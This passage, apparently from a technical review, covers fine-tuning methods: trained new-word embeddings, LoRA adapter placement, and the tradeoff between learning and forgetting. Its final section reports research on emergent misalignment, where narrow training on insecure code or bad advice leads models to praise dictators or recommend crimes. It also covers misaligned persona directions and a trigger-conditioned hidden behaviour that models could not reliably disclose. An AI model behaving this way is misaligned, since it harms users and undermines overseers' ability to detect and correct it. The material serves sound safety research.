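| Other phrasings | 75% | 96% |
| Two new words together | 52% | 76% |
| An answer that is *not* of the named kind | 24% | 11% |

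The second group of words also received about ten times as much training, which included some of the test phrasings and requests with "not", so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. Because training changed the same kind of parameter for both groups, the difference in generalization came from how they were trained.

The new words seem to work largely by using abilities the model already had. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to define a new word, it often generated a usable description, though its training included no definitions. They had a stronger model turn these descriptions into ordinary instructions, which closed 83% of the gap on average. Some of the synonyms Gemma generated made little sense to people. One was "lack", for the word that produced single-sentence answers, and prompting Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to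 15.8.

### When an edit acts and how much it changes

In embedding experiments, the breadth of an edit can mean either which inputs trigger it or how much of the model's behavior changes once they do. The refusal word has no effect unless someone uses it, but when used it can make the model refuse almost any question. Petrov and colleagues saw an equally complete change in a model that had learned four tasks and performed each about a quarter of the time when not told which to do. With a prefix trained for sorting in ascending order, the model did that task 95% of the time and never did the other three.

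A trained prefix affects the model's behavior only on requests that include it. Without any further training, a developer can extend that effect to everything the model does by adding the prefix to every request.

Standard specificity tests therefore reveal little about a new word, because it gets a perfect score on any set of prompts that doesn't include it. A more informative test uses the word where its usual effect would be wrong, as in the requests for an answer that was *not* of the named kind. On those requests, the words trained on one phrasing still moved the model 24% of the way toward the behavior the user had asked it to avoid.

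## Where adapters are placed, and what the model learns and forgets

A new word affects only prompts that contain it, but an adapter on a weight matrix acts on every input. Training an adapter on one task can therefore change the model's performance on others. Trials of adapter placement measure either learning, which is improvement on the trained task, or forgetting, which is the loss of other abilities. Some of the best-controlled trials measured only learning, so they can't show which placement changes a model more broadly. Tests of forgetting would also miss new behavior such as emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

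### What attention and MLP adapters learn

The original LoRA paper recommended adapters on the attention matrices alone, and many later papers followed it. Thinking Machines found that this choice limits learning. In supervised training of Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters did worse than MLP adapters of about the same size, and adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve results. The ranking was the same in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where each layer has many separate MLPs and uses eight of them for each token.

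Attention adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A difference in how fast attention and MLP adapters learn is a more plausible explanation than too little capacity, and it would fit the theory that MLPs pick up fixed associations sooner than attention does. The attention adapters probably had enough capacity. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. An attention-only adapter of rank 1 would have about a million parameters in this model, which should be enough to hold them.

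*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar order of placements when Llama 2 7B was trained on programming problems and their solutions. The researchers put adapters on attention, on the MLPs or on both, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Attention adapters gave the lowest scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and most of the benefit of adapting both came from the MLPs. Placements were compared at equal rank, so the MLP adapters also had more parameters than the attention adapters.

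Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on code made higher-rank changes to MLP matrices than to attention matrices. A low-rank adapter should therefore restrict learning more in an MLP than in attention, which makes the advantage of the MLP adapters harder to explain by rank.

Neither group measured forgetting separately for attention and MLP adapters. Their results show where a small adapter learns fastest, but a developer who wants to preserve the model's other behavior would also need to know what each placement damages.

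### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting when they compared LoRA on every matrix with full fine-tuning. Their measure was the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, all unrelated to the training data. They also searched for a good learning rate for each method.

After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems and averaged 54.5% on the three other tests. The model trained with rank-256 LoRA adapters solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. The LoRA model forgot less but also learned less, so this result alone can't show whether LoRA protects other abilities better than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning.

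Biderman and colleagues plotted each model's score on the target task against its average on the other tests at many points during training, so that they could compare forgetting between models that had learned equally well. On code, LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. When the training data was programming problems and solutions instead of raw code, rank-256 adapters reached 49.8% on HumanEval, matching full fine-tuning's best score of 49.7%, and caused less forgetting.

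The result differed for mathematics, where full fine-tuning offered the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Training on mathematical web pages raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 29.3% with full fine-tuning and 20.3% with LoRA, while the two methods caused almost the same forgetting. Biderman and colleagues note that the web pages contain many ordinary English sentences, which may have helped the model keep its general abilities with either method.

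*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also compared the methods at equal success on the target task and found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more, even though it trains far fewer parameters.

### Placement in hybrid models

*Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured learning and forgetting for six adapter placements in two hybrid language models. These models combine attention with recurrent components, which carry a compressed summary of the text from one token to the next. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use a recurrent component and the other six use attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has both side by side in each of its 36 layers. Every layer of both models also has an MLP.

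They trained adapters in each placement separately on 2,000 examples of school mathematics, code or general conversation. The models learned most with attention adapters. After training on mathematics, Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 29.7% to 39.8% with attention adapters and to 38.3% with MLP adapters. Falcon's score rose from 38.3% to 55.5% with attention adapters and to 50.8% with MLP adapters.

The GSM8K scores after training on code or conversation are the most informative about forgetting, because scores on the other tests changed much less. All figures in the table are percentages.

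| Adapters on | Qwen after code | Qwen after conversation | Falcon after code | Falcon after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 18.4 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| MLP | 20.3 | 14.5 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| Recurrent components | 10.2 | 24.2 | 32.0 | 48.8 |
| Attention and MLP | 9.8 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent components and MLP | 22.7 | 16.4 | 35.2 | 47.3 |
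| All three | 7.8 | 14.1 | 35.9 | 43.0 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that attention-only placement protects best against forgetting in both models, but their figures only partly support this. After code training, Qwen's score fell by 11.3 points with attention adapters, compared with 9.4 with MLP adapters and 7.0 with adapters on both the recurrent components and the MLPs. Attention adapters did protect Qwen best after training on conversation, and Falcon best after training on code. In the last column, every placement improved the score, so no forgetting occurred there.

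Many of the differences are also too small to trust. Borobia and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed and tested it on just 128 to 256 GSM8K problems, so each score has a standard error of about two to four points. The gap between Qwen's attention and MLP adapters after code training is too small to distinguish from test noise, but the 11-point gap after conversation training is probably larger than test noise alone would produce.

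Attention adapters were also much smaller. All placements used rank 16, which gave Qwen 1.08 million trainable parameters in attention and 5.31 million in the MLPs. The learning rate was also the same for all placements, so the larger adapters may have changed the model more. But size can't explain all the differences between placements, since adapting attention and the MLPs together in Qwen sometimes did more damage than adapting all three components.

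Training attention and MLP adapters together on mathematics cut Qwen's GSM8K score to 14.8%, half its original level, although training either one alone raised it. Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention and the MLPs adapted in incompatible ways while the recurrent components stayed fixed. If so, a developer can't predict the effect of editing two sites from the effects of editing each one alone. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show whether the drop is reproducible.

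The learning results appear to contradict those from Thinking Machines, but the trials differed. Thinking Machines used far larger models, tuned the learning rate for each placement and, in supervised training, measured how well the model predicted text. Borobia and colleagues trained on few examples and scored answers to new problems. With so few examples, a larger MLP adapter may memorize solutions without getting much better at solving new problems. The hybrid models' design may also matter, since attention makes up only 4% to 6% of their parameters.

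### Adapting more matrices or layers

Putting adapters on more of a model's matrices can cause more forgetting without any extra learning. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial text and fiction. They put LoRA adapters either on the attention output matrix alone or on all four attention matrices.

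The table compares each trained model's perplexity with that of the original GPT-2. The fourth column shows the average improvement on each kind of text right after training on it. The last column shows how much worse the final model was than the original on the seven kinds of text it had seen earlier.

| Adapted matrices | Rank | Learning rate | Improvement on new text | Worsening on earlier text |
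|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 0.001 | 24.3% | 11.7% |
| All four | 8 | 0.001 | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Output | 16 | 0.001 | 24.5% | 13.3% |
| All four | 16 | 0.001 | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Output | 8 | 0.0003 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| All four | 8 | 0.0003 | 24.0% | 15.8% |

At rank 8 and the higher learning rate, the four-matrix adapters learned about as much as the output adapter but caused almost twice as much forgetting. They also had three times as many trainable parameters. Doubling the output adapter's rank doubled its parameters but raised forgetting by only 1.6 points, so the number of parameters probably explains little of the difference in forgetting.

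The learning rate explains more of the gap in forgetting, which shrank from 9.9 points to 1.8 at the lower rate. At that rate, the four-matrix adapters also learned more than the output adapter did. Testing only the higher rate would have made the choice of matrices look far more important than it does here.

Yao and colleagues also found that how a matrix is changed affects how much the model forgets. Their method, GAIN, multiplies a matrix's entries by learned scaling factors instead of adding a low-rank matrix. One version, which scales the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, improved GPT-2's perplexity on new text by 17.9% and on earlier text by 12.9% relative to the original model. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the attention output matrix, trained for longer at the lower learning rate, improved perplexity on new text by about as much (17.6%) but worsened it on earlier text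 by 7.2%. GAIN therefore preserved performance on earlier text better, even though it changed two kinds of matrix and the LoRA adapter changed only one.

GAIN argues that LoRA causes forgetting by adding output directions that the original matrix could not produce. But a square matrix of full rank can already produce outputs in every direction, so LoRA cannot add new ones. The limited size of GAIN's changes could also explain its results. When it scaled only the attention output matrix at a learning rate of 0.001, all its scaling factors stayed between 0.94 and 1.06.

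The evidence on layers comes from BERT, an older model that turns text into representations for classification. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) trained BERT on four language tasks in turn and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task fell from its peak. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA on the query and value matrices.

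Much of this protection may reflect weak learning by LoRA, since accuracy on a barely learned task has little room to fall. Even after forgetting, the fully fine-tuned model ended with higher average accuracy over the four tasks, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher.

Pandey also froze different parts of BERT, whose twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11:

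| Trained parts | Trainable parameters | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 and 11 | 14.8 million | 14.8% |
| Layer 11 | 7.7 million | 13.2% |
| Layer 11 without its attention | 5.3 million | 5.2% |
| No transformer layers, only the classifier | 0.6 million | 3.1% |
| LoRA on all layers | 0.3 million | 2.6% |

Freezing the attention in layer 11 cut forgetting by more than half, even though two-thirds of the trainable parameters were still trained. This is evidence against the idea that attention is always safer to train. But Pandey did not test training the layer's attention with its MLP frozen. Pandey also gives no accuracy figures for these versions, so the one with frozen attention may have forgotten less only because it learned less.

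Averages can also hide severe damage to a single task. When Pandey added two more tasks to the sequence, average forgetting with LoRA was still only 5.6%, but accuracy at recognizing paraphrases fell by more than 35 points.

### How a site can learn more without forgetting more

A simple approximation shows why evidence about learning doesn't settle which site forgets more. Let *D* be a list of all the small weight changes at a site. Let *g* be the direction that reduces the loss on the target task fastest, and let *H* describe how sharply the loss on other text curves as the weights change. If the original model is already close to its best on that other text, then

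$$\text{learning} \approx g^{T}D, \qquad \text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,D^{T}HD$$

Doubling *D* doubles the learning but quadruples the forgetting. The model learns quickly from an adapter placed where *g* is large, but how much it forgets also depends on *H*, which can be large or small there. So even if MLP adapters learn more than attention adapters, they could cause more, less or about as much forgetting at the same level of learning.

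An attention adapter can forget less than an MLP adapter at full strength, but more when the two are matched for learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the MLP adapter scores 4 for learning and 4 for forgetting, while the attention adapter scores 2 for learning and 1.5 for forgetting. If halving the MLP adapter's changes lowered its learning to 2 and its forgetting to 1, it would learn as much as the attention adapter and forget less.

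The approximation breaks down for large changes, where forgetting may grow more abruptly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analyzed a simplified transformer with only attention layers. Their results suggest a fairly sharp transition from little forgetting to a lot as the weight change grows, and another as the number of layers grows. A comparison of adapter sites could therefore give opposite results on either side of such a transition.

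Researchers could settle the question for attention and MLP adapters with plots like those of Biderman and colleagues, if they matched the adapters' sizes and tuned their learning rates separately. Thinking Machines matched sizes and tuned rates but did not measure forgetting. Borobia and colleagues measured forgetting, but with only one learning rate and one training run per placement. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment comes closer, and its results suggest that how much a model learns matters more than which matrices are changed.

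### Different changes to the same matrices

The way an adapter changes a model's matrices affects how much the model forgets, even when the choice of matrices stays the same. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six kinds of adapter on the same matrices, with roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. They chose a learning rate for each method and repeated each run with three random seeds.

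PiSSA and MiLoRA differ from LoRA mainly in where an adapter starts within a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. PiSSA starts the adapter as the strongest pieces, and MiLoRA starts it as the weakest. DoRA adjusts the size and direction of a matrix's rows separately, while OFT and HRA apply rotations or reflections.

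The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on code. The first two columns are percentages of programming problems solved, and the last is the increase in loss on general text, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 36.99 | 54.76 | 10.73 |
| DoRA | 37.80 | 56.08 | 13.51 |
| HRA | 35.57 | 55.64 | 15.09 |
| MiLoRA | 37.80 | 54.06 | 22.61 |
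| OFT | 39.02 | 54.41 | 25.01 |
| PiSSA | 40.45 | 53.88 | 43.00 |

The methods solved similar numbers of problems, but PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA. LoRA forgot least in both models after training on code and in four of six comparisons after training on mathematics. In one of the other two mathematics comparisons, LoRA forgot the most when trained at the learning rate that gave the best accuracy.

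Li and colleagues then tested which directions in the matrices caused the forgetting. They restored the strongest, middle or weakest directions in every edited matrix to their original state and left the others as trained. For all six methods, restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting most, but its effect on learning varied widely. In models trained with LoRA on mathematics, it cut Llama's accuracy by 27 points but Qwen's by only one. In Qwen, at least, most of what the model had learned did not depend on the changes that caused most of the forgetting.

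The same researchers found a similar pattern in an image generator, a four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, after teaching it to draw 28 particular objects. LoRA and OFT reproduced the objects about equally well, but LoRA changed pictures from unrelated prompts less at all four adapter sizes. At the largest size, a measure of this change was 16.1 for LoRA and 44.9 for OFT. OFT did better at three of the four sizes on another measure, how well the model predicted noise in ordinary photographs, so which adapter seems narrower can depend on the test.

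Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only 25 clearly kept all the relevant conditions the same across methods in a main comparison, including the data, the adapted matrices and the number of trainable parameters. Only seven clearly tried at least three learning rates for each method and chose among them using separate validation data. Many published differences between adapters may therefore come from unequal conditions.

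A developer can also restrict training to selected entries within an adapter. A common selection method, gradient attribution, is to run a few examples through the model and pick the entries with the largest average gradients. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with choosing entries at random.

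They first had to remove a hidden difference in edit site. LoRA's addition to a matrix is proportional to *BA*, so the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to *A* contains *B*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Because *B* starts at zero, every entry of *A* has a gradient of zero before training. Gradient attribution at that point can select only entries in *B*, whereas random selection normally draws from both matrices. Sun and colleagues therefore used each method to select 10% of the entries in *B*, or about 1.65 million.

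After Qwen2.5 3B was trained on code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing in turn, its average loss on the first four tasks had risen by 0.294 with entries chosen at random and by 0.449 with entries chosen by gradient. The model forgot less with random entries in all seven runs, as did a second model, Phi-2, in all four of its runs. About four-fifths of the difference in Qwen came from the medical task.

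With random entries, the model also learned each task slightly less well at first, so part of their advantage could come from the usual tradeoff between learning and forgetting. That tradeoff doesn't explain all of it, because the final loss on the earlier tasks was also lower with random entries in six of the seven runs. No choice of entries was clearly more accurate on medicine and law, the two tasks where Sun and colleagues could measure accuracy reliably. Reversing the order of the tasks changed forgetting by more than any choice of entries did.

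As in the experiments on locating knowledge, measuring which parameters matter for a task was a poor way to choose which ones to train. Gradient attribution tended to select the attention output matrices and the MLP up-projections, but a further test did not show that selecting them caused the extra forgetting.

### Which layers suit which kind of change

The best depth for an adaptation can depend on what has changed between the original data and the new data. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained one block of layers at a time in image classifiers and froze the rest. They tested three kinds of change:

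- The images themselves changed, for example through added noise or blur. Training the first block worked best.
- The classes stayed the same but contained different examples, such as new kinds of vegetable. Training a middle block worked best.
- The link between image and label changed, for example when the researchers reversed the numbering of the classes. Training the last layer worked best.

In each case, training only the best block gave higher accuracy on new images of the changed kind than training the whole network. For images with noise and similar defects, the first block's advantage was almost three percentage points.

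A small network that calculates *v*ᵀφ(*Bx*) shows why, where *B* is the first layer, *v* is the last and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If a camera fault turns each image *x* into *Tx*, and *T* has an inverse, then replacing *B* with *BT*⁻¹ restores the original output for every image without any change to the last layer. If instead the correct answer for every image changes sign, replacing *v* with −*v* is enough.

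Editing the right layer can therefore have a usefully broad effect, because a few examples are enough to correct the network's responses to images it has not seen. Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can fail in an idealized case of the first kind, because training adjusts the last layer to fit the few examples and makes the network's responses to images unlike them worse.

Their results for a vision transformer on two real datasets follow the same pattern. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting varies by hospital, and FMoW contains satellite images in which the shapes of buildings vary by region and year. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the new hospitals or regions.

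| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues did not test the adapted networks on the original data, so these accuracy figures measure learning and how well it generalizes, but not forgetting. The advantage of training only the first block over training the whole network shrank when there were more noisy images to train on.

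In another experiment, they adapted a classifier to one unlabeled, noisy image at a time by making its predictions more confident and consistent. Without adaptation, its accuracy on ImageNet-C, a large set of such images, was 46.5%. Adapting the whole network raised this to 47.8% when they restored the original weights after every image. When they kept the changes from one image to the next, the changes built up and damaged performance on almost all images, reducing accuracy to 1.8%. Adapting only the first block avoided this damage and raised accuracy to 49.0%, even though they kept the changes.

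Later work has applied the idea to other models, with mixed results. *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders* (2023) chose layers using Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. Training only those layers beat full fine-tuning on two language tasks, roughly matched it on six and did worse on two. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It freezes some regions of the model and gives the others LoRA adapters of different ranks. The tests vary image quality, scene layout, objects and instruction wording one at a time, then all together.

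## Why narrow training of an adapter can change behavior broadly

An adapter with far fewer parameters than the model it modifies can still change the model's answers to almost any question. Although LoRA causes little forgetting, training a small adapter on one narrow task can add new behavior on inputs very different from the training data. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

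Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user makes an ordinary programming request, and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The trained models wrote insecure code, but they also sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found them 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise from training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. The intentions implied by the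 answers in the training examples seem to matter too.

In many models, narrow training does not consistently cause broad changes in behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the training task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it.

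### Adapters that act like a constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what an adapter does inside a model when narrow training generalizes widely. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on examples that implied something without stating it, then asked the model about the unstated part. Three of their tasks were:

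- **Risk.** The model learned to pick the risky option in many invented situations, or always the safe one. The test asked about its attitude to risk.
- **Locations.** The model learned distances and directions between real cities and a place called, for example, "City 12345". The test asked which city this was and for other facts about it.
- **Functions.** The model learned the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name. The test asked for a description of the function.

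All the adapters had rank 64. Each covered either all three MLP matrices in every layer or only the MLP down-projection in one layer.

Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter had rank 64, so it could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, but in nearly all 780 pairs of recorded vectors, the two lay along almost the same line. The comparison ignored length and sign, so the vectors could still differ in size or point in opposite directions along that line.

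An adapter acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations, when its response to the average input outweighs its response to what is particular about each input. If *m* is the average input and *e* is the difference between a particular input and that average, then

$$Dx = Dm + De$$

The first part, *Dm*, is the same for every input. If all the training examples show the same tendency, a large *Dm* can reduce the error on all of them, and the training data contain no off-topic examples on which it would increase the error.

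Wang and colleagues then removed the adapter and added its main direction to the original model as a steering vector. In early layers, this worked about as well as the adapter on the functions task, though less consistently. Training a steering vector from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks. On the locations and functions tasks, they added this vector only at the tokens of the invented name, which is similar to training an embedding for a new word, but later in the model.

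One possible explanation is that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many later computations. Pushing activations toward one of these concepts would then affect every computation that uses it. Consistent with this, the direction learned by a model trained to choose safe options corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The evidence is weaker for models trained on functions, where the directions had no readable meaning and different random seeds produced quite different vectors.

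Adapting more layers did not make the learning more general. On the locations and functions tasks, the all-layer adapters learned almost nothing that carried over to the test questions, while some single-layer adapters learned things that did. Wang and colleagues suspect the all-layer adapters overfitted the training examples. However, they compared these adapters with the best single layer for each task, and the two setups also differed in which MLP matrices they adapted.

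A constant vector can also produce behavior that depends on the prompt. In another task, the model learned to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. Adding a trained vector at the last token of every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Later attention layers compute their queries from the altered activations, so the vector can make them attend to the trigger and change the output only when the trigger is present. Restoring the original queries in those layers stopped the trigger from working. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report reliably that it had such a trigger.

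Wang and colleagues did not train adapters on attention, so their results can't show whether attention adapters would also behave like constant vectors.

### How small an adapter can be

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter on one MLP down-projection. In Qwen2.5 14B, which has nearly 15 billion parameters, such an adapter has about 19,000 trainable parameters. They also released the datasets of harmful medical, financial and extreme sports advice that many later studies use.

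An adapter with few parameters can still make a large change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. It sets the scaling constant α to 256 for the rank-1 adapter, as in earlier work, and to 64 for the rank-32 adapters. In the standard LoRA formula, the multiplier α/*r* is therefore 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the others. This lets the rank-1 adapter make a large change along its one output direction even if the numbers in *A* and *B* stay small.

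In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also compared a rank-1 adapter on one down-projection with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They trained models to make risky choices, write insecure code, or get another person to say a secret word, then asked the models about these behaviors, for example whether they wrote secure or insecure code. The table shows how often the answers matched the trained behavior.

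| Trained behavior | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The rank-1 figures come from the best layer for each behavior, which probably inflates them a little. The test also measured how well a model could describe its behavior, not whether it gave misaligned answers. Still, it shows that a change along a single direction at one layer can carry over from writing code to answering questions about that code.

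The steering vectors for different behaviors had little in common. In one model, the vectors for insecure code and risky choices were nearly at right angles, and adding either vector did little to make the model report the other behavior. A steering vector can therefore affect many prompts related to one behavior without affecting every kind of behavior.

The post *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* found that adapters in a single layer could cause misalignment. The effect was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. All the adapters also made the model less coherent, so some of its strange answers may reflect general damage.

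### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), they found that the general solution has a lower training loss and is more stable than the narrow one.

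One possible reason is that a broad change is simpler to learn than a narrow one. If an adapter adds a constant vector that pushes the model toward bad advice, it does so on every topic. To give bad advice only about medicine, the model would also have to learn to cancel that push on other topics. When every training example is medical, learning to do so doesn't reduce the training loss.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. No strong training run gave better alignment on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This fits Soligo and colleagues' argument, although a search over schedules can't rule out narrow solutions that other training methods might find.

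The broad solution may also be easy because the model already contains much of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found an internal feature in GPT-4o for a misaligned persona, or character, and could make the model more or less misaligned by adjusting that feature.

Nadaf looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker's supposed character. Nadaf used these differences to find four main directions for each of four topics, including code. The average overlap between topics was 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

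Adding these directions to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. An adapter can therefore cause misaligned answers by strengthening something the model can already represent, without storing thousands of separate bad responses.

Misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmful examples from three topics and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics within the same task than to other tasks within the same topic. For example, a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to become a bad finance tutor than a bad critic of medical writing. A test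 that varies only the topic could therefore make the change look more uniform than it is.

### The same harmful data under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA can spread misalignment more widely than full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on the insecure-code examples, using either full fine-tuning or rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers, and tested it on eight questions unrelated to code. Over four training runs, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. When they trained with LoRA on secure code instead, the rate was about 0.1%.

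The choice between attention and MLPs can't explain this tenfold difference, because both methods changed both components. The learning rates and training software differed, but a gap remained when Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA with the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning. The misalignment rates were then 3.5% for LoRA and 0.12% for full fine-tuning, though misalignment didn't spread in one of the five LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model.

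Openly harmful training data produced a different pattern. The figures below show the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, based on one training run for each combination.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

Training on bad medical advice changed behavior broadly with either method, so a developer can't rely on full fine-tuning to keep the effects of harmful training narrow, even in this model.

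Drake and Eberstadt also estimated a persona direction by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. They then examined weight changes in the attention output matrices and MLP down-projections, which write to the residual stream. After LoRA training on insecure code, these changes overlapped with the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times after full fine-tuning. The pattern did not appear with a second persona direction built without the misaligned answers, so it may be specific to the first one.

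### Capacity and distance

Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Training instead strengthens the model's existing misaligned persona, which also helps reduce the error on insecure code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the separate mechanism, so it can teach the task without relying on the persona. They also argue that bad medical advice is already close to the persona, so learning it produces broad misalignment with either method.

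The effect of rank supports part of this account. As rank rose from 1 to 8, 32 and 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3%. The rank-64 model also wrote insecure code more often than the rank-1 model. But every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so these differences could come from the higher rank, from better learning of the task, or both.

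Other evidence fits the account less well. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study by FAR.AI, also proposes that a shortage of trainable parameters pushes models toward general misalignment. It tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at about rank 50, but in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment the effect had nearly disappeared close to that rank. Drake and Eberstadt also found no peak at low rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

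The size of the weight changes does not explain why full fine-tuning avoided misalignment, because penalizing large changes never raised the misalignment rate above 1.12%. Full fine-tuning also did not cause misalignment early in training and remove it later, since the rate never exceeded 0.75% at any point tested.

Harmfulness alone doesn't explain the spread either. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on four kinds of harmful data and had each kind rated for how openly harmful it was. They also measured how much the error on the training data changed when they moved each trained model's activations along the persona direction.

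| Training data | Openly harmful, 0 to 100 | Misaligned answers | Effect of the persona on training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

The four datasets rank in the same order by the persona's effect on training error as by their rates of misalignment, but not by their harmfulness ratings. However, a random ordering of four items would match one time in 24. The researchers also measured the persona's effect after training, when the models already differed in misalignment, so the effect may partly reflect that misalignment instead of predicting it.

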